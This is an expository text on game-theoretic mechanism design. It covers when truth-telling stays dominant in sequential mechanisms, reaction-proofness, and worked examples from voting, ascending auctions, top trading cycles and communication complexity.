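Because of the third condition, the designer can't stop until $f$ gives the same outcome for every profile that is still possible, but she doesn't need to know the exact types. In the serial dictatorship, agent 1 takes a if her ranking is abc or acb (best item first). If agent 2 then takes b, she has claimed only that she prefers b to c, which is true of three rankings. Six profiles remain, all with the outcome (a, b).

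As long as an agent has been honest, exactly one of the available sets contains her type. After she lies, none of them does, and her honest plan may prescribe any choice there because following the plan never leads to that situation.

In a gradual mechanism, when the other agents' plans are fixed, every deviation by agent $i$ amounts to impersonating some type. Suppose she follows an arbitrary plan and play ends at $z$. An honest agent of any type that fits her last claim at $z$ would have made the same moves and reached the same $z$. A gradual mechanism is harder to analyse than a direct mechanism only because the other agents can follow many more plans.

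A profile $\theta$ is *consistent* with some agents' plans if play can reach the end point that $\theta$ fits while those agents follow these plans. Let $x\,R(\theta_i)\,y$ mean that outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ for type $\theta_i$. Wang and Zheng show that truth-telling is dominant in a gradual mechanism exactly when

$$f(\theta^1)\;R(\theta_i^1)\;f(\theta^2)$$

for every agent $i$ and any two profiles $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ that are consistent with the same plans of the others. In a direct mechanism, the same plans of the others are simply the same reports, and the condition reduces to strategy-proofness. In a tree, the others may react to agent $i$, so their reports can differ between $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ even though their plans are the same.

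### Pruning and relabelling

Restricting attention to gradual mechanisms loses little generality, because any mechanism that implements $f$ in dominant strategies can be turned into one. Chew and Wang (2022), in *Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle*, describe the two operations required. Pruning deletes every part of the tree that no type profile reaches in equilibrium. Relabelling then renames each remaining action as the set of types that choose it. For example, if the serial dictatorship also allowed agent 1 to take nothing, pruning would remove that option because no type would choose it. Relabelling would then turn "take a" into the set {abc, acb}.

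Pruning preserves dominance because it can remove inequalities that dominance requires but never add any. Any plans in the pruned tree can be extended to the original tree by adding arbitrary instructions for the deleted points. Play under the extended plans stays within the pruned tree, since every move it uses is one that some type makes there. The outcomes are therefore the same in both trees, and every comparison in the pruned tree is also a comparison in the original. As Chew and Wang note in their work on information design, the same two operations work for Bayesian equilibrium and obvious dominance.

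Wang and Zheng argue that gradual mechanisms are also broad enough for practical purposes. Designers usually choose sequential mechanisms for simplicity, privacy or credibility. These benefits tend to come from what agents learn on the equilibrium path, which pruning leaves intact.

### Splitting and coalescing

To *split* an action $a_i$ at an information set $h_i$, the designer takes all the end points at which $a_i$, chosen at $h_i$, was agent $i$'s last claim, and joins them into one new information set. She divides $a_i$ into two disjoint non-empty sets, $a_i^1$ and $a_i^2$, and asks agent $i$ at this new information set which of the two contains the agent's type. Nobody moves afterwards, so no other agent can react to the answer. The answer doesn't affect the outcome either, because $f$ was already constant on the profiles that remained at each end point.

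*Coalescing* applies when agent $i$, after choosing $a_i$ at $h_i$, always moves again at one particular information set $\bar h_i$ and has learned nothing in between, so that $\Theta_{-i}(\bar h_i)=\Theta_{-i}(h_i)$. Here $\Theta_{-i}(h_i)$ is again what she knows at $h_i$ about the others' types. Coalescing replaces $a_i$ at $h_i$ with the finer claims from $\bar h_i$. Any agents who move between $h_i$ and $\bar h_i$ still see only what they saw before, so they do not observe the finer claim.

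Splitting is a special case of Thompson's superfluous move, and coalescing is also on his list, so we only need to check that honest plans still correspond to honest plans. The other agents have the same plans before and after either change. Splitting turns each of agent $i$'s plans into two, one for each possible last answer, and both lead to the same outcome as the old plan whatever the others do. Coalescing turns the plan "choose $a_i$, then $b$" into "choose $b$" and leaves her other plans unchanged, apart from instructions for $\bar h_i$ that she would never have used. In both cases, matching plans lead to the same outcomes, and an honest plan for a type matches an honest plan for the same type. Dominant truth-telling therefore requires the same inequalities in both mechanisms, apart from repetitions, so it holds in one exactly when it holds in the other.

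### Illuminating gives agents new ways to react

*Illuminating* divides an information set $h_i$ into two non-empty parts, $h_i^1$ and $h_i^2$. The moves, the outcomes and the other agents' information sets do not change. Agent $i$ remembers what she has learned, so her later information sets divide in the same way where necessary.

In each of her new plans, she follows one old plan from $h_i^2$ onwards and another everywhere else. In the reversed serial dictatorship, the message about agent 2's ranking turned agent 1's three plans into nine in this way.

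Agent $i$'s own incentives do not change. With the others' plans fixed, any plan of hers reaches at most one of the two parts, so some old plan would have done the same thing there. Dominance already required her honest plan to be at least as good as every old plan against each combination of the others' plans, so the extra information can't give her a better deviation.

Aviad Rubinstein and colleagues use the same observation in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020), with two players, Alice and Bob. If a change gives Alice more strategies and doesn't change Bob's, a strategy that was dominant for Alice stays dominant. In some mechanisms, a series of such changes produces a tree in which every move is public, and truth-telling is dominant for Alice but only an ex post best reply for Bob. The difference affects communication as well as robustness, because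 for some social choice functions a sequential mechanism needs exponentially more communication to achieve dominance than to achieve ex post equilibrium.

Truth-telling may no longer be dominant for an agent $j$ in Bob's position, because agent $i$ may now learn something about $j$'s moves. Suppose every agent except $i$ and $j$ follows a fixed plan, and compare the outcome when $j$ is honest with the outcome when she impersonates another type. If her honesty leads agent $i$ to $h_i^1$ and her lie leads agent $i$ to $h_i^2$, agent $i$ can now reward the lie or punish the honesty. In every other case, agent $i$ behaves on both paths as some old plan would have, so the old inequality still holds for $j$. Illuminating therefore adds only one kind of comparison to those that dominance requires.

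### When does an illumination preserve incentives?

An illumination preserves incentives if agent $j$ does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying whenever her claim decides which of two things agent $i$ learns. This must hold however agent $i$ responds in each case, as long as agent $i$'s responses are consistent with what agent $i$ has already claimed about herself.

To state the condition formally, take two type profiles, $\theta^1=(\theta_i^1,\theta_j^1,\theta_{-i,j}^1)$ and $\theta^2=(\theta_i^2,\theta_j^2,\theta_{-i,j}^2)$, where $\theta_{-i,j}$ stands for the types of everyone except $i$ and $j$. Both $\theta_i^1$ and $\theta_i^2$ have to fit what agent $i$ has claimed by the time she reaches $h_i$. The illumination preserves incentives if

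$$f(\theta^1)\;R(\theta_j^1)\;f(\theta^2)$$

for every agent $j$ other than $i$ and all such profiles that satisfy three premises:

1. $(\theta_j^1,\theta_{-i,j}^1)\in\Theta_{-i}(h_i^1)$, so the others' claims in $\theta^1$ fit what agent $i$ knows at $h_i^1$.
2. $(\theta_j^2,\theta_{-i,j}^2)\in\Theta_{-i}(h_i^2)$, so the others' claims in $\theta^2$ fit what she knows at $h_i^2$.
3. Some plans $\sigma_{-i,j}$ of the remaining agents are consistent with both profiles.

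Here $\theta_j^1$ is agent $j$'s true type and $\theta_j^2$ is the type she considers impersonating. The types $\theta_i^1$ and $\theta_i^2$ describe how agent $i$ responds in each case, and neither has to be her true type. The premises still hold if we swap agent $i$'s two responses or agent $j$'s true and false types, so each choice of types gives four inequalities to check.

The reversed serial dictatorship fails the test. Agent 1 is the informed agent $i$, and agent 2 is $j$. If agent 2's true type is abc and her false report is bac, agent 1 can respond so that agent 2 gets item b when she tells the truth and item a when she lies.

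In the original order every inequality holds, because an honest agent 1 already has her favourite item when agent 2 learns about it.

### Two harmless disclosures can be harmful together

The third premise fixes the remaining agents' plans, not their types. This matters, for example, when three voters choose between candidates A and B by majority vote. Voter 1 votes first, then voters 2 and 3 vote without seeing each other's votes.

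Suppose the designer discloses voter 1's vote to voter 3 only, and voter 1 prefers A. If voter 2 votes A, voter 1 can make A win by voting A, whatever voter 3 does. If voter 2 votes B, voter 1 would make B win by voting B, so she can't gain from it. Truth-telling therefore stays dominant, and by symmetry the same is true if the designer discloses the vote to voter 2 only.

But if she discloses it to both of them, they can each plan to vote against whatever voter 1 chose. Voter 1 then gets B by voting A and A by voting B, so truth-telling is no longer dominant for her.

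The condition detects this. Suppose voter 3 already sees voter 1's vote, and we illuminate voter 2's information set. Let the votes be $\theta^1=(A,B,B)$ and $\theta^2=(B,A,A)$. Voter 3 votes differently in the two profiles, but the plan "vote against voter 1" fits both. The winners are $f(\theta^1)=B$ and $f(\theta^2)=A$, and a voter 1 who prefers A prefers the second. If voter 3 could not see voter 1's vote, none of her plans would fit both profiles, and this comparison would not arise. Whether a disclosure is safe depends on what the designer has already disclosed to other people.

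### A local form of obvious dominance

The incentive-preservation condition resembles obvious dominance, which Li (2017) introduced in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. Obvious dominance compares the worst outcome from honesty with the best outcome from a deviation, so it allows for others behaving differently in the two cases. Under the incentive-preservation condition, agent $i$ may also behave differently in the two cases, but the comparison concerns a single information set of a single agent, and everyone else follows a fixed plan.

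The majority vote illustrates the difference. Voter 1's worst outcome from voting A is that B wins, and her best outcome from voting B is that A wins, so her honest vote is not obviously dominant, whatever the designer discloses. Disclosing her vote to voter 3 alone still preserves incentives, because under the condition voter 1 can consider each possible vote of voter 2 separately.

In the other direction, Wang and Zheng observe that if truth-telling is obviously dominant in a gradual mechanism, every illumination of that mechanism preserves incentives. The worst outcome agent $j$ can get from telling the truth is at least as good as the best outcome from lying, so truth-telling remains optimal however others react. Mackenzie (2020), in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, relies on a similar fact to convert mechanisms into *round tables*, in which agents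 take turns making public announcements about their types. This conversion makes every earlier move visible at once, whereas illuminating divides one information set at a time, which a designer needs if some disclosures are safe and others are not.

### Two voters and three candidates

Wang and Zheng illustrate all three operations with an example that has two voters and three candidates, L, M and R. Type L ranks L first, then M, then R. Type R has the opposite ranking. Type M likes M best and is indifferent between the other two. The rule elects L if both voters are type L, R if both are type R, and M otherwise.

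In the sequential mechanism, voter 1 first says whether she is of type M. Voter 2 hears the answer and makes her own report. If voter 1 said she was not of type M, she then says whether she is L or R.

```
1 reports M ──────┬─ 2 reports M:                  M
                  └─ 2 reports L or R:             M
1 reports L or R ─┬─ 2 reports L ─┬─ 1 reports L:  L
                  │               └─ 1 reports R:  M
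                  ├─ 2 reports M ─┬─ 1 reports L:  M
                  │               └─ 1 reports R:  M
                  └─ 2 reports R ─┬─ 1 reports L:  M
                                  └─ 1 reports R:  R
```

Voter 1 does not see voter 2's report, so her three later decision points form one information set. Five steps lead from this tree to the direct mechanism.

1. *Splitting.* If voter 1 reported M and voter 2 reported "L or R", the designer now asks voter 2 which of the two she is. M wins regardless.
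2. *Coalescing.* Voter 2 learns nothing between "L or R" and this extra question, so she can choose among L, M and R at once. She now has the same three options whether or not voter 1 reported M.
3. *Coalescing.* Voter 1 also learns nothing between her two moves, so she too reports L, M or R at once. Voter 2 still learns only whether the report was M.
4. *Illuminating, in reverse.* The designer stops telling voter 2 whether voter 1 reported M. Voter 2's two information sets become one.
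5. *Coalescing.* Voter 2 now knows nothing about voter 1 when she reports, so she might as well report at the start. Both voters report simultaneously, as in the direct mechanism.

The splitting had to come before the reversed illumination because the designer can merge information sets only if they offer the same actions, and voter 2 at first had two options after M and three otherwise. Wang and Zheng treat step 5 as coalescing by adopting the convention that every agent has a move at the start, possibly with only one option. Voter 2's real choice then merges with her initial one-option move.

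Only step 4 needs checking. The table gives the winner for each pair of reports.

| | 2 reports L | 2 reports M | 2 reports R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reports L | L | M | M |
| 1 reports M | M | M | M |
| 1 reports R | M | M | R |

Strategy-proofness for voter 1 requires comparing winners within a column, because voter 2's report stays the same when voter 1 lies. Once voter 2 learns whether voter 1 reported M, voter 2 can change her report in response. If either voter 1's honest report or her lie is M, she then has to compare every winner in her honest row with every winner in the row for the lie. The third premise imposes no restriction because there is no third voter.

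If voter 1 is of type M, her honest row contains only her favourite, M. If she is of type L, her honest row contains L and M, while the row for M contains only M, so honesty gives her at worst M, which is the most she can get by reporting M. The same argument works for type R. Honesty does at least as well as lying in all 36 comparisons. Because the illumination preserves incentives, truth-telling is also dominant in the original sequential mechanism.

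Voter 1 could also report R when her type is L. Voter 2 can't tell these two reports apart, so strategy-proofness alone rules out a gain. Even if voter 2 could, type L would get L or M by being honest and M or R by lying. The designer could therefore make voter 1's whole report public. Truth-telling in this example is obviously dominant even in the direct mechanism, so no disclosure could do harm.

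### The chain theorem

Wang and Zheng prove that the same procedure works for any gradual mechanism. The designer first splits claims until every end point identifies a single type profile, then picks an agent's last information set on some path. If the agent has learned nothing since their previous move, the designer coalesces the two moves. Otherwise, that previous move also leads to other information sets that differ only in what the agent has learned. If one of these offers the same actions, the designer merges it with the original set, reversing an illumination. If none does, the agent must move again after at least one of them, and the designer repeats the step at the agent's last information set on that branch. This search succeeds because the tree is finite. Each coalescing or merger leaves the agent with fewer information sets, and when every agent has only one left, the result is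 the direct mechanism.

A gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof social choice function has dominant truth-telling if and only if some chain of splittings, coalescings and reversed illuminations turns it into the direct mechanism and every illumination in that chain preserves incentives.

We can see why by following the chain backwards from the direct mechanism, where truth-telling is dominant because $f$ is strategy-proof. Undoing a splitting or a coalescing can't change that, and an illumination leaves truth-telling dominant exactly when it preserves incentives. Once an illumination has destroyed dominance, no later step can restore it, since each mechanism can have dominant truth-telling only if the one before it does.

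The argument also shows that if truth-telling is dominant in the sequential mechanism, every illumination in every chain preserves incentives. A designer can therefore check whichever chain is easiest and reject the mechanism if any illumination in that chain does not preserve incentives.

A mechanism that discloses a lot has to pass the test many times, and some social choice functions allow no disclosure. In one example, two neighbours each report a colour, green or white, for their own fence, and the designer paints each fence as reported. Each neighbour has a favourite colour for her own fence but cares much more that the other's fence is green. This rule is strategy-proof, because a report affects only the reporter's own fence. But if neighbour 2 learns neighbour 1's report before making her own, she can plan to report green only if neighbour 1 reports white. A neighbour 1 whose favourite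 is green then does better by lying and reporting white.

Wang and Zheng characterise all such cases. They consider the smallest possible disclosure, in which one agent puts off choosing between two of her types until she learns the answer to one yes-or-no question about the others' types. If every disclosure of this kind gives somebody a reason to lie, truth-telling can't be dominant in any gradual mechanism where an agent learns something about the others before she acts. If at least one gives nobody a reason to lie, the designer can build a mechanism of this sort in which truth-telling is dominant. The designer lets the agent report the two types as a pair, collects everyone else's full reports, tells the agent the answer, and then asks her to choose between the two. In the serial dictatorship, for example, agent 2 could put off choosing between abc and acb until she knew whether agent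 1 had taken a.

### What gradual mechanisms leave out

Wang and Zheng exclude chance moves during play, although an outcome may itself be a lottery. In their work on the sure-thing principle, Chew and Wang handle chance moves by shifting all random draws to the beginning. The designer draws a gradual mechanism at random and publicly announces which one the agents will play.

A more substantial restriction is that agents cannot contradict themselves. Suppose an agent with ranking abc falsely claims that b is her favourite, and b then goes to someone else. If the designer now offers her a choice between a and c, she can answer honestly by taking a. In a gradual mechanism, though, she can only choose among rankings with b on top, none of which is hers. The *menu mechanisms* of Mackenzie and Zhou (2022), in which agents repeatedly pick from menus of possible assignments, do offer an honest answer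 after a lie. This lets Mackenzie and Zhou study a stronger form of dominance, which requires honesty to be optimal even for an agent who has already lied. Chew and Wang's own definition of a gradual mechanism is also looser. An action may include types that the agent has already ruled out, as long as her claims together still fit at least one type. The agent in the example could then report the set of rankings that place a above c, which includes her own.

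Pruning also removes moves that no type uses in equilibrium, and these moves can affect whether truth-telling is dominant. Suppose agent 2 in the serial dictatorship could cancel the whole allocation after seeing agent 1's choice, leaving both with nothing. No type of agent 2 would ever cancel, so pruning would remove the option and leave the familiar tree, in which truth-telling is dominant. In the full mechanism, however, agent 2 could plan to cancel if and only if agent 1 took a, and an agent 1 who likes a best would then do better by taking b. Dominance in the pruned mechanism is therefore necessary but not sufficient for dominance in the full one, and a designer who wants to keep unused moves has to check them separately.

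The designer may have good reason to keep unused messages. In Whitmeyer's two-agent example, nobody sends the third message in equilibrium, but its presence eliminates the Bayesian equilibrium in which both agents lie. Pruning would delete the message and bring that equilibrium back.

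## How much can participants learn before truth-telling stops being dominant?

To use the chain theorem, a designer has to transform her mechanism step by step into the direct one and check every disclosure on the way. Wang and Zheng also give a condition, *reaction-proofness*, that she can check on the original tree. They prove that, for a strategy-proof social choice function, it is equivalent to dominant truth-telling. A simpler condition that follows from it lets other agents learn an agent's actions once nothing that happens later matters to her. This condition covers both ascending auctions and a well-known method of exchanging items.

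### Reaction-proofness

Suppose agent $i$ makes a claim at one information set, and her next move comes at either $h_i^1$ or $h_i^2$, depending on what the others do in the meantime. She has made the same claims about herself in both cases, so if she plans to act differently in the two cases, she is reacting to the others.

A gradual mechanism for $f$ is reaction-proof if, for every such pair of information sets and every other agent $j$,

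$$f(\theta^1)\;R(\theta_j^1)\;f(\theta^2)$$

for all type profiles $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ that satisfy two premises:

1. $\theta^1$ fits everybody's claims at some point in $h_i^1$, and $\theta^2$ fits everybody's claims at some point in $h_i^2$.
2. Some plans of the agents other than $i$ and $j$ are consistent with both profiles.

This test differs from the one for a single illumination only in that $h_i^1$ and $h_i^2$ need not offer the same actions, so the designer doesn't have to split and merge moves first. In the example with two voters and three candidates, voter 2 has two options if voter 1 reported M and three otherwise, and the chain to the direct mechanism took five steps. To check reaction-proofness, the designer needs to examine only voter 2's pair of information sets, using the same comparisons as before.

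If a mechanism is not reaction-proof, truth-telling is not dominant. Take two profiles that violate the condition, so that type $\theta_j^1$ strictly prefers $f(\theta^2)$ to $f(\theta^1)$. Let agent $i$ play like an honest $\theta_i^1$ from $h_i^1$ onwards and like an honest $\theta_i^2$ everywhere else, and let the remaining agents follow the plans in the second premise. Agent $j$ then gets $f(\theta^1)$ by telling the truth and $f(\theta^2)$ by impersonating $\theta_j^2$, so lying is better for her against these strategies.

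For the converse, suppose agent $j$ gains by lying against some plans of the others. If some profile of the others' types fit their claims at both the end point she reaches honestly and the one she reaches by lying, strategy-proofness would make honesty at least as good. So no profile fits both, and some other agent $i$ must have made incompatible claims on the two paths while following a single plan. Passing through the same information sets would have led agent $i$ to make the same claims, and moving more often on one path would only have narrowed her earlier claims. She must therefore have made the same claim on both paths at some point and then reached two different information sets. Reaction-proofness covers exactly such pairs and rules out the gain.

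### Waiting until an agent no longer cares

Wang and Zheng call their simpler condition *indifference reaction-proofness*. It applies to the same pairs of information sets. If play can reach a point in $h_i^1$ and a point in $h_i^2$ under the same plans of the agents other than $i$ and $j$, then at one of the two points, all outcomes that are still possible must be equally good for agent $j$, whatever her type.

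One point is enough because a reaction needs two different responses. If agent $j$ is indifferent to everything that follows one of the points, we can pretend that agent $i$ responds there as she does at the other. She then no longer reacts to anything, and strategy-proofness applies. In symbols, let $\theta_{-j}^*$ be types of the other agents that fit their claims on both paths at the points from which $j$ is indifferent. For an agent $j$ of type $\theta_j^1$,

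$$f(\theta^1)\;\sim\;f(\theta_j^1,\theta_{-j}^*)\;R(\theta_j^1)\;f(\theta_j^2,\theta_{-j}^*)\;\sim\;f(\theta^2),$$

where $\sim$ means "equally good". The outer steps follow from indifference and the middle one from strategy-proofness.

The two-voter mechanism meets this condition, because M wins as soon as voter 1 reports M. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. As we saw, the designer could safely publish voter 1's whole report, even though the winner may still be L or M after a report of L, and M or R after a report of R, and voter 1 cares which. A designer who relied on indifference alone would reject this harmless disclosure.

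### Menu mechanisms

The idea of waiting until an agent is safe comes from *Menu mechanisms* (Mackenzie and Zhou, 2022). In that paper, menus list an agent's own possible assignments, such as schools or jobs, and each agent cares only about her own assignment. The paper's version of reaction-proofness requires that whenever one agent can infer something about another's choices, the other agent's assignment is already final at one of the two points concerned.

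They use this condition to obtain their stronger form of dominance, which also covers agents who have already lied. A strategy is *everywhere-dominant* if continuing with it is optimal from every point in the tree, whatever the others have done or will do. Picking one's favourite from each menu is everywhere-dominant if the mechanism is reaction-proof, the rule is strategy-proof, and the following conditions also hold:

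- Each agent might have any strict ranking of her assignments.
- For each agent, the menus either never offer again what she has picked, or never offer again what she has turned down.
- Agents break ties between equally good assignments consistently.

The proof assumes that an agent has a profitable deviation, then replaces the other agents' plans, one agent at a time, with honest plans for some type. Reaction-proofness ensures that the deviation remains profitable after each replacement. Once all the other agents are honest, this contradicts Mackenzie and Zhou's earlier result that no deviation can be profitable in that case.

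An agent may be able to infer someone else's choice from her own menu, so hiding every move does not always make a mechanism reaction-proof. Mackenzie and Zhou construct a serial dictatorship in which the agent with top priority sees no moves but can infer the other agent's first choice, and truth-telling is not dominant. Deferred acceptance, a common procedure for assigning students to schools, avoids this problem. Each school provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest, who each apply to another school. Other students' choices affect whether a student has to choose again, but her menu depends only on which schools she has already tried. If each student sees only her own menus, nobody can respond to anybody else's application.

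Hiding moves can never harm everywhere-dominance, provided that agents can still follow their honest plans. Revealing moves, by contrast, can never harm obvious dominance. In one of Mackenzie and Zhou's examples, the designer has to decide whether to put two decision points in the same information set. Putting them together makes honesty everywhere-dominant but not obviously dominant, and separating them does the reverse.

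Mackenzie and Zhou's theorem does not apply directly to auctions, because it requires that a participant could rank the outcomes in any order, and a bidder always prefers to pay less. They extend it to auctions by adding the missing preferences and then pruning the mechanism. Wang and Zheng's conditions do not require every ranking to be possible.

### What bidders may learn in an ascending auction

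An auctioneer sells one item by the second-price rule. Each bidder's value is a whole number from 1 to $m$, and the price $p$ starts at 1. At each price below $m$, every remaining bidder stays or leaves. An honest bidder stays if her value is above $p$ and leaves if it equals $p$.

- If two or more bidders stay, the price rises by 1.
- If one bidder stays, she wins and pays $p$.
- If nobody stays, the auctioneer picks a winner at random from those who left at $p$, and the winner pays $p$.
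- If the price reaches $m$, the auctioneer picks a winner at random from those who remain, and the winner pays $m$.

Auction theorists have long held that the auctioneer can safely announce what happened at earlier prices. Announcing moves at the current price, however, can stop truth-telling from being dominant. In an example by Wang and Zheng with two bidders and $m=2$, the auctioneer tells bidder 2 whether bidder 1 stayed at price 1, and bidder 2 plans to copy whatever bidder 1 did. Suppose bidder 1's value is 2. If she honestly stays, so does bidder 2, and the winner pays 2, so bidder 1 gains nothing. If she leaves, bidder 2 leaves too, and bidder 1 has an even chance of getting an item worth 2 for a price of 1, an expected gain of 0.5.

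The random tie-break is essential here because it lets a bidder who leaves still win, though only if nobody stays. Bidder 2's plan rewards such a bidder by ensuring that nobody stays.

The next example has three bidders. Bidders 1 and 2 decide simultaneously whether to stay or leave, and the auctioneer tells bidder 3 only whether both stayed. If bidder 2 leaves, bidder 3 hears "no" whatever bidder 1 does, so bidder 1 can affect the message only if bidder 2 stays. That leaves four cases, depending on bidder 1's value and bidder 3's reaction. The last two columns give bidder 1's expected payoff.

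| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 3's plan | Honest | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | does the opposite of bidder 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | copies bidder 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | does the opposite of bidder 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1 | copies bidder 1 | 0 | −1/3 |

If bidder 1's value is 2, honesty means staying, and she can win only at a price of 2, while leaving means losing to bidder 2. If her value is 1, honesty means leaving with nothing, while staying might make her pay 2 for an item worth 1. Honesty is at least as good as lying in all four cases, and the same argument holds for bidder 2, so truth-telling remains dominant despite the disclosure.

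Truth-telling would stop being dominant if the auctioneer instead told bidder 3 whether *at least one* of the others had stayed. If bidder 2 leaves and bidder 3 stays only after a "yes", a bidder 1 with value 2 gets nothing by staying but has a one-in-three chance of a profit of 1 by leaving.

Wang and Zheng generalise this to any number of bidders and prices. In their auction, bidders move in a fixed order at each price, and everyone sees all moves from earlier prices. The next bidder also learns whether at least two bidders have stayed at the current price. She sees the individual moves at that price only if they have.

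Truth-telling is dominant in this auction because it satisfies indifference reaction-proofness. The auction continues past a price only if at least two bidders stay, so a bidder who left at an earlier price has lost and is indifferent to everything that follows. This is why all earlier prices can be public. At the current price, suppose bidder $j$'s decision determines whether bidder $i$ learns that two bidders have stayed. Then some third bidder must have stayed, so $j$ loses if she leaves, and $i$'s reaction to her leaving can't affect her.

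They also prove that the auctioneer can't disclose anything more in this auction without destroying dominance. Any further disclosure would let some bidder $i$ distinguish the case where everyone before her has left at price $p$ from a case where exactly one bidder, $j$, has stayed. Suppose $j$'s value is $p+1$. Bidder $i$ can plan to leave if everyone else has left, but stay until the price reaches $p+1$ if $j$ has stayed. If all the other bidders leave by price $p$, $j$ makes no profit by staying, because she can win only at a price equal to her value. If $j$ leaves, she has some chance of winning at $p$, for a profit of 1.

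### Trading cycles

The top trading cycles algorithm assigns $n$ items to $n$ agents. Each item has a priority order over the agents, and its owner is the highest-ranked agent still in the market, so an agent may own several items or none. Each owner points to the owner of her favourite remaining item, possibly herself. The agents in each cycle trade and leave the market with their favourite items. The algorithm then repeats with the remaining agents and items. The resulting social choice function is strategy-proof.

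Chew and Wang designed a sequential version in which agents reveal their rankings bit by bit. Each stage has up to three steps:

1. *Renunciation.* Owners simultaneously either claim one of their own items or renounce them all.
2. *Designation.* If nobody has claimed an item, owners simultaneously name another owner as a trading partner.
3. *Assertion.* An owner who claimed an item, or whose designation is part of a cycle, chooses a specific item and leaves.

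An owner whose trading partner is still in the market keeps that partner and doesn't have to move again at the next stage. When owners do move, they learn which agents and items are still in the market, but not whom anyone has designated.

That secrecy is necessary. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own items a, b and c, and agent 1 ranks b first, c second and a last. All three have renounced their own items, and agent 2 designates agent 3. If agent 3 could see agent 1's designation, she might designate agent 1 if agent 1 had designated her, and agent 2 otherwise. If agent 1 honestly designates agent 2, then agents 2 and 3 trade with each other and agent 1 is left with a. If agent 1 designates agent 3 instead, those two trade and agent 1 gets c.

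In Chew and Wang's version, an agent can change what the others learn only by leaving the market. She leaves if she claims an item or if her designation completes a cycle, since she is then part of that cycle. Otherwise the others see the same thing whomever she designated. So if her choice determines which of two information sets another agent reaches, she has already left on at least one of the paths, and her assignment there is final. Wang and Zheng use this to prove that truth-telling is dominant for every priority structure, though obvious dominance is not always available for this algorithm.

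In Mackenzie and Zhou's menu version, agents point at items instead of owners and see only their own menus. The designer also has to fix the order in which agents move, for example by always calling on the lowest-numbered agent who has to choose. Otherwise one agent's choice might determine whether another moves before or after a group of other agents has traded, and the second agent could tell which had happened from the items left on her menu.

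### No disclosure destroys ex post incentives

All of these restrictions serve to keep truth-telling dominant. Truth-telling is an ex post equilibrium in any gradual mechanism for a strategy-proof social choice function, however much the agents learn.

To see why, let the others be honest and let their types be $\theta_{-i}$. Since every deviation in a gradual mechanism amounts to impersonating some type, agent $i$ can only replace the honest outcome $f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})$ with $f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})$ for some type $\theta_i'$. By strategy-proofness,

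$$f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\;R(\theta_i)\;f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),$$

so she can't gain. The argument never mentions information sets. It also implies that truth-telling is a Bayesian equilibrium for every probability distribution over types.

This result concerns plans made at the start of the game, so it doesn't guarantee that honesty remains optimal after someone has departed from it. Mackenzie and Zhou prove a stronger result for menu mechanisms. If every move is public and the other conditions of their theorem hold, honesty is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every type profile, even without reaction-proofness.

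How much a designer should give up for dominance depends on how seriously she takes the plans that rule it out. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* calls such plans "crazy", since a player who follows one is not maximising her own payoff. In the two-bidder auction this is true once bidder 1 has left. A bidder 2 with value 2 would then earn 1 by staying, but a plan to copy bidder 1 makes him leave for an expected 0.5. But if both bidders have value 2 and bidder 1 expects the plan, she leaves, and each earns 0.5 instead of the zero they would get by telling the truth. A bidder who could commit to copying the other, perhaps because they meet in many auctions, would have good reason to do so. Unlike ex post equilibrium, dominance protects the seller against this kind of collusion.

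Nagel and Saitto (2025) propose an intermediate standard, as-if dominance, and argue that it can explain why online platforms such as eBay chose the auction formats they did.

### What dominance costs in communication

A mechanism's communication is measured by the largest number of bits the agents might have to send. Aviad Rubinstein and colleagues show that implementing a social choice function in dominant strategies can require exponentially more bits than implementing it in ex post equilibrium. They construct a function for Alice and Bob that needs a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of items in ex post equilibrium.

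The example has $m$ items, where $m$ is even, and considers all ways of splitting them into two halves. Alice cares about only one split. She values one of its halves at 4, the other at 1, and anything else at 0. For every split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The social choice function takes Alice's split, gives Bob the half he wants, and gives Alice the rest.

With 20 items there are 92,378 possible splits. Alice can name hers in 17 bits, and Bob can then answer with a single bit. Bob would need 92,378 bits to report his whole type, one for each split.

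If Alice also has to say which half she prefers, Bob can plan to give her the other one, which gives her a reason to lie. The designer can prevent this by asking only for the split. Alice gets nothing if she names the wrong split, so telling the truth is dominant, and the mechanism still needs little communication.

This solution fails if there are two sets of $m$ items, with preferences of the same kind over each, and each player's total value is the sum of their values for the two sets. Alice names a split for each set. Suppose Bob plans to give her the worse half of each set if she names her two true splits, but the better half of the first set if she names the true split there and a certain false one for the second. She then gets 1 + 1 = 2 if she is honest and 4 + 0 = 4 if she lies about the second set. Handling the sets one after the other doesn't help, because Bob can choose Alice's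 half of the second set based on what she said about the first.

Truth-telling is still an ex post equilibrium, since an honest Bob always takes the halves he wants. With 20 items in each set, the players send 36 bits. The direct mechanism makes truth-telling dominant, but Bob must send 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that in any dominant-strategy mechanism, the number of bits sent must grow at essentially the same rate as in the direct mechanism.

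The proof considers a mechanism with so little communication that Bob can reveal only a small part of his type. For most pairs of splits, all four of his possible answers therefore remain open. If Alice's true pair is one of these open pairs, and she has to make a move that distinguishes it from another pair with one split in common, Bob can punish honesty as above. In a dominant-strategy mechanism, the two pairs must therefore lead to the same move. Any two open pairs are linked through a third that shares a split with each of them, so all open pairs must lead to the same move every time Alice moves. The mechanism then ends without revealing which splits Alice cares about, although the outcome depends on them.

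Payments don't solve the problem. Under ex post equilibrium, the players can work out the outcome first and any payments afterwards, because an honest Bob won't base his answers in the second part on what Alice said in the first, but dominance must allow for a Bob who does. To extend their result to mechanisms with payments, Rubinstein and colleagues add types of Alice who value every set of items at 0. Such an Alice cares only about money, so if her payment could still vary after she moved, Bob could use it to reward her for lying.

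The gap is at most exponential because players can replace any sequential procedure with a simultaneous one at no more than an exponential increase in communication, and ex post and dominant incentives coincide when everyone moves at once. The gap can also be much smaller. As Rubinstein and colleagues point out, Dobzinski showed in 2016 that the two kinds of incentives always require similar amounts of communication in two-player auctions of several items if bidders can have any valuations under which extra items never reduce a bundle's value. The exponential gap arises because Alice and Bob can have only a few, carefully chosen kinds of preferences.

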